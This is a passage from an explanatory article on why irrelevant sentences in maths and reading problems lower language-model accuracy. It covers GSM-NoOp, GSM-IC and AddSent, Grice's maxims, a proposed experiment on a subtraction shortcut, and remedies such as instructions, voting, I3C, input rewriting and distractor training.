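The harm also differs between models. *GSM-Noise*, which alters school problems to resemble messy real input, reports that noise can harm the reasoning of open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models are more robust. According to The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*, another set of tests found that larger models were no less vulnerable, and that Llama-3.1-8B stopped responding altogether when it received irrelevant context. If a test only marks answers right or wrong, that lack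 of response would count as distraction.

Even a single random word makes a model more likely to repeat that word, so no text is perfectly neutral. Researchers should therefore compare a distractor with several bland sentences rather than one.

### Grice's maxims and the presumption of relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" that people understand one another by assuming that speakers cooperate. He described this assumption as a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under the maxim of relation, a speaker should be relevant. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. Someone who asks a colleague for a lift home and hears "My car is at the garage" takes the answer to be no, although the colleague said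 nothing about lifts. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature.

In the kiwi problem, the writer says that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. A cooperative writer would include this only if it mattered (the maxim of quantity) and had a bearing on how many kiwis Oliver has (the maxim of relation). It would have a bearing if small kiwis didn't count, and the answer would then be 185. The word "but" strengthens this impression by signalling that the remark qualifies what came before. When Yang and colleagues had a language model write distractors for school problems, they told it to avoid "but", "however" and "though".

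A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction because it isn't part of the literal meaning of the words. For example, "Five of them were a bit smaller than average, and he kept those too" makes sense. So the literal answer to the problem is still 190, but a model that answers 185 has answered a question the writer might have meant.

Language models can make inferences of this kind at least some of the time. Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* reports average scores on one test of linguistic pragmatics (the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words) of 3.39 for five language models, 2.80 for Serbian students and 2.34 for participants in the United States. GPT-4 scored highest of the 155 people and models. This makes it plausible that a model would look for a reason the small kiwis were mentioned, but we can't tell from a test score whether it did so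 in any particular answer.

Viewers have no similar reason to presume that a patch in a photograph is relevant. A camera records both a bee and the leaves behind it, though nobody chose the leaves to help identify the bee. The photographs used to train a classifier are therefore full of irrelevant background. School problems, by contrast, contain almost nothing the solver doesn't need, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models fail on irrelevant remarks partly because they trained on such problems.

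That suggestion fits two explanations. A model could learn the rule "use every number" from such problems, which would be a shortcut. It could also learn, correctly, that people who write problems don't waste words, and conclude that a stray fact must matter. Both lead to 185. They predict different behavior only when the text shows that the writer did not select the details, as in a form that records the same facts every day. A model using the shortcut would still use the number, but one relying on the writer's choice of details would have no reason to.

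An inserted sentence can also alter the meaning of the original words, whereas a patch changes only the pixels it covers. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence about Kim's mother, "she" in the original question became ambiguous. Image classification has a different ambiguity, because a classifier must give one label to a photograph that shows two things, while a maths problem specifies what to find.

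The label "fly" fits neither a bee nor a traffic light. Text errors most resemble this image error when no reading of the input supports the answer, as when a sentence about Honda led Llama-3 to name Japanese as the original language of a French work. The answer 185 is weaker evidence of a mistaken association because a sensible person could defend it.

### Are GSM-NoOp's remarks really irrelevant?

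*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the accuracy drop on GSM-NoOp came from remarks that a reasonable solver might use. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their problems with new names and numbers, but according to the post they never released GSM-NoOp. The post therefore describes a new set, made in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a remark meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. Two language models then judged whether each remark was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

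GPT-5.5 approved only 117 of the 945 remarks (12.4%), even though Opus had been instructed to avoid ambiguity. With all 945 remarks inserted, accuracy fell almost exactly as much as in the original study. With only the 117 approved remarks, it fell by zero to two percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

The 117 remarks are in effect neutral insertions, and they did little harm. This is good evidence against the idea that extra text generally lowers accuracy, at least for these three models and for insertions this short. If about 95% of the answers were correct, the standard error with 117 problems would be about two points, so the test could have missed a real drop of three or four points but was very unlikely to miss one of thirty.

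It is weaker evidence that the models were reasoning well about the other remarks. Some of those plainly change the answer. One says officials reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a model that adjusts the score is right. But another rejected remark says the goods were on sale for €12 each last month, which a careful reader can ignore when working out the current cost. The problem about Liam's school supplies, which o1-preview got wrong, is similar.

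The filter removed some fair distractors along with the unfair ones. If auditors reject every remark that might tempt a solver, only harmless remarks remain, and evidence of a real shortcut would disappear from the results along with the ambiguity. The auditors also disagreed about which remarks to reject. The other auditor passed 36% of the remarks, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops on its larger selection were also indistinguishable from zero, which strengthens the result, but no people checked either selection.

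Mirzadeh and colleagues checked their generated problems by reading ten random samples from each template and reviewing any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The second check would rarely catch an ambiguous problem, because at least two of the 25 models are likely to choose the intended reading. In their published reply to critics, they discuss statistics but not ambiguity.

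The best evidence in "GSM-Symbolic" that models don't merely misjudge what the writer wants is that seeing eight solved GSM-NoOp problems did not help Llama3-8B or Phi-3. If misjudgment were the only problem, the examples should have taught the models to ignore the extra remark. But both models were small and might have failed to learn this for other reasons.

A warning tests the same idea more directly. If a model errs only because it assumes that every fact matters, telling it that some don't should restore its accuracy. In October 2024, a ChatGPT user reported that a free version solved the kiwi problem once the prompt explained that test questions need not follow the conventions of ordinary conversation, but this is a single anecdote. Warnings helped less in larger tests on GSM-IC. A warning recovered about five points of accuracy for code-davinci-002. In *System 2 Attention (is something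 you might need too)* (2023), telling LLaMA-2-70B-chat to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy. When the same model first extracted the relevant parts of the problem and then solved those, accuracy rose by about 12% with random distractors and 10% with on-topic ones.

LLaMA-2 could therefore often identify the irrelevant sentence, but a warning did not reliably make it ignore that sentence. An innocent assumption about the writer's intentions doesn't explain this well. However, GSM-IC's inserted sentences mostly concern other people and subjects, so the result may not apply to remarks like the one about small kiwis, where the assumption is more reasonable.

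The dispute makes GSM-NoOp's 2024 scores hard to interpret. Chance and the general tendency of extra text to lower accuracy don't explain GPT-4o's drop well, but nobody can say how much of the rest came from ambiguous problems while the dataset remains unpublished.

### What people do with irrelevant information

Around 1980, researchers at an institute for mathematics teaching in Grenoble asked 97 primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on the ship. The problem has no solution, but 76 pupils worked out an age from the numbers, for instance by adding them to get 36.

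The pupils presumably knew that livestock doesn't determine anyone's age. The usual explanation is that school had taught them to expect every problem to have an answer, which they could find by doing something with the numbers. That expectation works on nearly every exercise a child meets. It is a shortcut by the definition used for neural networks, and it is also an assumption that the teacher is being cooperative.

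The captain problem differs from a distractor test because the right response to it is to refuse to answer. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* describes a closer equivalent for models, made by adding logical traps to existing maths problems. It notes that such problems are rare in the real world, so models, like the pupils, have had little practice with them.

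Irrelevant facts also mislead people when a problem does have a solution. Shi and colleagues cite three psychological studies, from 1979, 1999 and 2002, as evidence that irrelevant information can significantly lower the accuracy of some children and even adults. In the 1999 study, Maria Chiara Passolunghi and colleagues found that children who were poor at solving word problems remembered less of the relevant information and more of the irrelevant than good solvers did. The researchers connected this with working memory, the ability to hold and update information during a task, and with difficulty suppressing what isn't needed.

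We can't tell from these studies how people would do on GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp. According to the Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* (2024), anyone who answered 190 to the kiwi problem did as well as "the average grade school kid". Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a pupil who understands mathematics to vary as much as the models do, but they report no test of pupils. In question answering, people who read AddSent's passages did far better than the systems of 2017. A brief search found no study that gave people and language models the same distractors in maths problems, though one may exist.

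Even with such a comparison, the cause of a shared error would be hard to infer. A child may subtract the five kiwis because she failed to suppress a number she had read, or because her teacher has never mentioned a number without a reason. A model may subtract them because similar sentences in its training data led to subtraction. All three causes lead to 185. Few other wrong answers are likely, since the problem has one spare number and subtraction is the obvious thing to do with it, so o1-mini and Llama3-8B may have reached 185 through different internal processes.

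If many careful adults also answer 185, the problem probably has two readings and the experimenter should rewrite it. But error rates alone can't settle this. Most of the Grenoble pupils gave the captain an age, and that doesn't make 36 a defensible answer. It helps to show people the official solution afterwards and see whether they say they overlooked something, which indicates a slip, or defend their answer, which indicates an ambiguity.

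If people avoid an error that a model makes after an insertion, the problem is probably fair. But the model may have failed by chance or because extra text of any kind lowers its accuracy, so the error doesn't prove that it learned a shortcut.

### An experiment on one shortcut

Suppose someone claims that a current model subtracts the size of any subgroup a problem mentions. This rule could work on ordinary school problems, where six of a baker's rolls are usually mentioned because somebody ate, sold or burned them. Researchers could check this by counting how often subgroups call for subtraction in the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. If most don't, the rule would be a poor shortcut and the claim would be less plausible.

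The test needs new problems, such as: "Nadia bakes 36 rolls on Monday and 48 on Tuesday. How many rolls has she baked?" The correct answer is 84. The researchers write several versions of each problem and record in advance what the rule predicts.

| Version | Added text | Correct answer | Answer if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 84 | 84 |
| Neutral | "The bakery opened six years ago." | 84 | 84 |
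| Subgroup | "Six of Tuesday's rolls have seeds on top." | 84 | 78 |
| New number | "Nine of Tuesday's rolls have seeds on top." | 84 | 75 |
| Daily form | "The bakery's form has a line for seeded rolls every day. Tuesday's entry is six." | 84 | 78 |

1. **Check the problems with people.** Adults who don't know the purpose of the study solve every version, then see the official answer and say whether they accept it. The researchers drop any problem on which someone makes a reasonable case for another answer. They do this before running the model, so that its mistakes can't influence which problems stay in.
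2. **Choose problems of suitable difficulty.** A current model would almost never fail on the example above. The real problems should have more steps, so that the model solves perhaps nine out of ten without any added text.
3. **Measure the baseline.** The model answers each original several times, along with two harmless rewordings. Every version gets the same number of runs.
4. **Count the predicted answer separately.** An answer of 78 to the subgroup version supports the rule. An answer of 90 would mean that the model added the six, and 71 would look like an ordinary mistake.
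5. **Compare the versions.** The analysis can use the same kind of equation as Długosz and colleagues, with an adjustment for each problem's difficulty, but with the predicted wrong answer in place of a correct one.

If the model gave the predicted answer on 0.5% of neutral versions and 3% of subgroup versions, about 430 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same problems in every version should slightly reduce the number needed.

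If the wrong answers came from random variation, 78 would appear no more often in the subgroup version than in the original. If extra text of any kind made the model less accurate, 78 would appear about as often in the neutral version as in the subgroup version. The same would be true if the model followed the cruder rule "use every number", because the neutral sentence also contains a six. If the model's answer changes from 78 to 75 when six becomes nine, the model must be using the number in the remark.

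The daily form distinguishes the shortcut from a reasonable assumption that the writer mentioned seeded rolls because they matter. Since the form asks for seeded rolls every day, their inclusion is no sign that they matter to this question. If the model still subtracts them as often as before, it is not relying on the writer's choice of details. A lower error rate would be harder to interpret, since the new wording might also stop the model from recognising seeded rolls as a subgroup. The researchers could then test a version that keeps the original remark and adds "Seeded rolls count like any others".

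Success on all these comparisons would show that the model follows the rule, but not that it learned the rule from problems in which subgroups disappear. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on problems where the mentioned subgroup nearly always has to be subtracted, and another on problems where it has to be subtracted only half the time, keeping the two sets otherwise alike. If the first copy answers 78 much more often on new problems, training data of this kind can produce the shortcut, though the original model could have acquired it another way.

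## Do the remedies remove the weakness or only the tested form of it?

If a model learns a shortcut in training, different training might remove it. Jia and Liang tried this on the question-answering system BiDAF, which then resisted AddSent's distractors but not slightly altered ones. Later remedies for language models recover some of the lost accuracy, but researchers have rarely tested them on new kinds of distractors.

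### Retraining on AddSent

Running all of AddSent on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang left out the crowd workers and used the program's uncorrected sentences. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original paragraphs and copies with a distractor added at the end. As a control, they trained another BiDAF on the original paragraphs alone.

They then tested both models on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores.

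| Test | Trained on originals | Trained with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The control did equally badly on both kinds of distractor, so AddSentMod is no harder in itself. Retraining added 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod. A system that had learned to check whether a sentence answers the question should have improved substantially on both. Jia and Liang infer that the system had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training. This new rule is also a shortcut, because it works on the training data but fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail.

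We can't tell which half of the rule mattered more, because AddSentMod changes the position and the fake answers together. Some real answers must be in the last sentence, and a system that always ignored it would have missed them, but the score on the original paragraphs fell by only 0.7. The fake answers probably mattered a good deal, since AddSent reuses a short list of them and rejecting "Jeff Dean" would rarely cause an error on ordinary questions.

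### Instructions, worked examples and votes

For GSM-IC, the maths problems with one irrelevant sentence, Shi and colleagues tried remedies that involve no training:

- **An instruction.** The prompt includes the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."
- **A worked example with a distractor.** The solved problem in the prompt asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have, and also mentions that Liz has 4 peaches. The solution never uses the peaches.
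- **A vote.** The model writes 20 solutions, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer wins.

These are the results for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, in per cent. The last column is macro accuracy, the share of the 100 base problems that the model solved no matter which sentence was added.

| Remedy | Variants solved | Base problems always solved |
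|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Instruction | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| Worked example with a distractor | 76.8 | 14.0 |
| Instruction and worked example | 78.1 | 17.0 |
| Vote over 20 solutions | 88.1 | 30.0 |

Without any added sentence, the model solved 95.0% of the problems, or 96.0% with a vote. The instruction therefore recovered about a quarter of the loss and the vote about two-thirds. Combining the instruction with the worked example was hardly better than using either alone, so the two probably correct many of the same errors.

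Replacing one worked example with four, all without distractors, raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On GSM-IC problems with more than two steps, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 70.8% to 69.4%, and from 76.0% to 70.6% when the prompt also included the instruction. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the examples. Seeing four problems in which every fact is needed may make the model more likely to use every fact in a new one.

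The right answer was among the 20 solutions for 99.7% of the variants, but even an unreliable model can reach such a rate in 20 tries. When the prompt contained no worked example, the model solved only 29.0% of the variants on a single try, yet the right answer was among 20 solutions for 96.5% of the variants. A right answer in the list is also useless without a way to pick it out.

The gap between 99.7% and 88.1% is more informative, because it means that on about 460 of the 4,000 variants the model found the right answer at least once but the vote chose a wrong one. A vote works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If 8 of 20 solutions are right and the other 12 give six different wrong answers, the right answer wins. In the bank account problem, however, the solutions from all three prompting methods subtracted the mother's rent and gave $66. If 12 of 20 solutions did that, $66 would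 win the vote.

Voting removes errors that vary from one try to the next but leaves those that a distractor produces consistently. These consistent errors are the most likely to come from a shortcut or from a problem with two reasonable readings. Even with voting, 70 of the 100 base problems got a wrong answer with at least one of the added sentences.

### What an instruction shows about the cause

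An instruction doesn't change the network, so when adding one corrects an error, the model must already have been able to solve the altered problem. Input length can't explain the error either, because the instruction makes the input longer.

That leaves two possible explanations, a reasonable assumption that every fact matters and a learned habit of using every number. If an instruction alone works, that doesn't show which explanation is right, because a prompt could correct the assumption or override the habit.

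However, most of the lost accuracy did not come back. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, also recovered about a quarter of its loss with chain-of-thought prompting, but gained only 0.4 points with least-to-most prompting. A mistaken assumption is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. The model may have failed to identify which facts the instruction referred to, or it may have identified them and used them anyway.

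### Marking the irrelevant facts

A more specific instruction can name the facts to ignore. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) describes I3C, a method that writes such an instruction for each problem. In one example, Steve is 5'6" and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the model is asked for Steve's height in inches (66 + 6 = 72). Mary's height is irrelevant.

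1. A program splits the problem into the question and separate conditions, each with at most one number.
2. A small language model turns each into an embedding. The program calculates the cosine similarity between each condition and the question, and the condition's average similarity to the other conditions. If either figure is below 0.5, the condition is a suspect. Here, the suspects are Mary's height and the 6 inches that Steve grows.
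3. The main model reads the problem and says, for each suspect, whether it is relevant to the solution. This check should clear the 6 inches.
4. The program puts these verdicts in front of the problem and tells the model to ignore the irrelevant conditions.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on two samples from GSM-IC, one of two-step problems and one of longer ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

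| Method | Two-step problems | Longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| General instruction to ignore irrelevant facts | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Deleting the facts judged irrelevant | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| I3C | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| I3C with eight worked examples | 96.0 | 94.1 |

The worked examples in the last row are the training problems whose conditions are least similar to their questions. When added to another prompting method, I3C also did about as well as a vote over ten solutions, in a quarter to half the time.

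Naming the irrelevant facts helped more than giving the general instruction, which suggests that the model had trouble identifying them. But I3C also raised accuracy on SingleEq from 90.3% to 97.8%, a larger gain than on the two-step GSM-IC problems. According to Wu and colleagues, SingleEq contains no irrelevant conditions, so the verdicts must help in some other way, perhaps because explaining why a fact is relevant is a first step in solving the problem. Some of the gain on GSM-IC probably comes from the same effect.

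The similarity check is also a weak point. The main model can keep a needed fact that the program wrongly flags, but it never checks an irrelevant fact that the program misses. A remark about five small kiwis in a problem about kiwis might well score above 0.5 and so go unflagged. On-topic distractors did the most harm in GSM-IC.

### Rewriting the input

Another approach removes the distractor before the model answers. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, the model first rewrites the input to keep only what is relevant, then answers from that version.

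In one GSM-IC problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy. Mary has three times as many and then adds 10, so she has 25. The problem also says that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem before answering, it left Max out and answered 25. Rewriting raised its accuracy on problems with on-topic distractors by about 10 points, but only to 61.3%.

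The researchers also tested whether leaving the original text in the prompt beside the rewritten version does harm. They used trivia questions with an opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure", which resembles CatAttack's suggestion of 175. Some of the opinions pointed to the right answer and others away from it.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with opinion | 62.8% |
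| With an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Rewritten version and original together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten version alone | 80.3% |
| Question without opinion | 82.0% |

The opinion continued to influence the model as long as it was in the prompt. When the opinion suggested a wrong answer, accuracy was 38% even with the instruction, compared with 82% with no opinion. This supports the idea that models can use text they have good reason to disregard.

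Wu and colleagues found the opposite on maths problems, where deleting the suspect facts worked less well than keeping them and marking them as irrelevant. They say this is because some of the deleted facts were needed. Removing the opinion from a trivia question carries little risk of losing needed information, but deciding what to keep in a maths problem can require working out much of the solution.

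Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty with three context engineering methods, which use a language model to refine prompts or keep organised notes. The methods improved performance only a little on tasks with distractors. They often removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task required, and distractors could mislead the language models doing the filtering.

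Rewriting also takes more computation, because the model must reproduce the relevant text before it answers. System 2 Attention reports that weaker models sometimes failed to copy long passages in full, but it doesn't measure how often.

### Training on more and harder distractors

BiDAF learned to recognise one type of inserted sentence. More varied training might leave a model fewer such cues to exploit. Yang and colleagues generated maths problems from graphs and trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems each, with different numbers of irrelevant quantities. For a two-step problem, "light" meant up to two distractors, "medium" three or four, and "hard" at least five. The training problems had up to 15 steps.

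The table shows the percentage of solutions with every step right. The test problems with distractors are an equal mixture of light, medium and hard.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
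| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training on hard distractors reduced the loss on problems of familiar length from 46 points to about 4, without making the model worse at clean problems. Training on light distractors also made the model harder to distract, but much worse at clean problems. It is unclear why a few distractors would hurt performance on clean problems when many did not, and chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason.

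The problems with 16 to 22 steps, which Yang and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution, differ from the training data only in length. The same program wrote all the distractors, using the same sentence patterns, so this experiment has no equivalent of AddSentMod. The model may have learned the right method, which is to work back from the question to the quantities it needs, but we don't know whether it would use that method on a word problem about shopping that includes an irrelevant remark about last year's prices.

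Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to rate partial solutions, using examples spoiled by irrelevant quantities or bad arithmetic, and then continued only the most promising solutions. On the longer problems with distractors, this raised the score of the model trained on hard distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%, and that of the model trained on clean problems from 13.2% to 15.8%. Checking the steps therefore did not make up for the lack of training on distractors.

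### Rewarding the model for finding the right source

Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models on a wider range of tasks. Their training questions came with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers, with two forms of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only a correct final answer. The other added a "rationale-aware reward" for copying or paraphrasing the hint in the reasoning. A judge model compared that part of the reasoning with the hint.

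The table gives average scores over 11 datasets when each question came with a hard negative, a distractor written for that question. The prompting row gives scores for a prompt designed to help a model find and use information in a large collection of text.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
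| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the source | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The DeepSeek model's score roughly quadrupled, but this exaggerates its improvement. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean,

11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁)

where each s is the score on one dataset, and a single very low score pulls this average down sharply. The model's score on customer-service tasks for a shop rose from 0.8 to 7.2. That change alone would have raised its average from 6.3 to about 17. The gain of 2.8 points for the largest model is a better guide to what a stronger model might get from this training.

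Rewarding models for the correct source as well as the correct answer gave the best average score for all three models, though not the best score on every dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer doesn't distinguish a model that used the evidence from one that remembered or guessed the answer. During training with the added reward, the share of reasoning misled by distractors fell steadily.

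Fine-tuning on distractors helped Yang and colleagues' model but seriously harmed both of Lee and colleagues' Qwen models. Yang and colleagues tested a small model on the kind of problem it had trained on, whereas Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had broad skills and tested them on other tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training. For example, Qwen3-30B's score on competition maths with hard negatives fell from 55.3 to 30.6, but the model may have become worse at maths rather than easier to distract.

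The gains from reinforcement learning extended to other tasks in tests of retrieval, reasoning, social bias and tool use. The test distractors came from different sources than those in training but were of the same three kinds: random documents, unrelated chat histories and hard negatives made by the same procedure. A model could have learned features that such distractors share. Lee and colleagues report that their method also improves performance on clean inputs, though their main comparison of training methods covers only inputs with distractors.

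### Do the remedies make models ignore relevant facts?

A model that ignores too much would do well on distractor tests but badly when an unusual fact matters. The clearest cases of lost information come from methods that delete or rewrite text. For the other methods, scores on clean problems are reassuring but only indirect evidence that the model still uses unusual facts. Yang and colleagues' model did no worse on clean problems after training on hard distractors. With Shi and colleagues' instruction, accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 58.8% on ordinary problems and rose from 77.6% to 78.7% on another set of maths problems. The source reward should discourage models from ignoring too much, since they earn it only by using the helpful information.

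Clean problems can't fully show whether a remedy removes the weakness, because their facts may not look like distractors. A stricter test would keep the suspicious remark and change the question so that the remark matters. In the bakery example, Nadia bakes 48 rolls on Tuesday, and six of them have seeds. The seeds are irrelevant to how many rolls she baked that day (48), but they matter if the question is how many of those rolls have no seeds (42). A model that has only learned to skip remarks about seeds would answer 48 to both questions.
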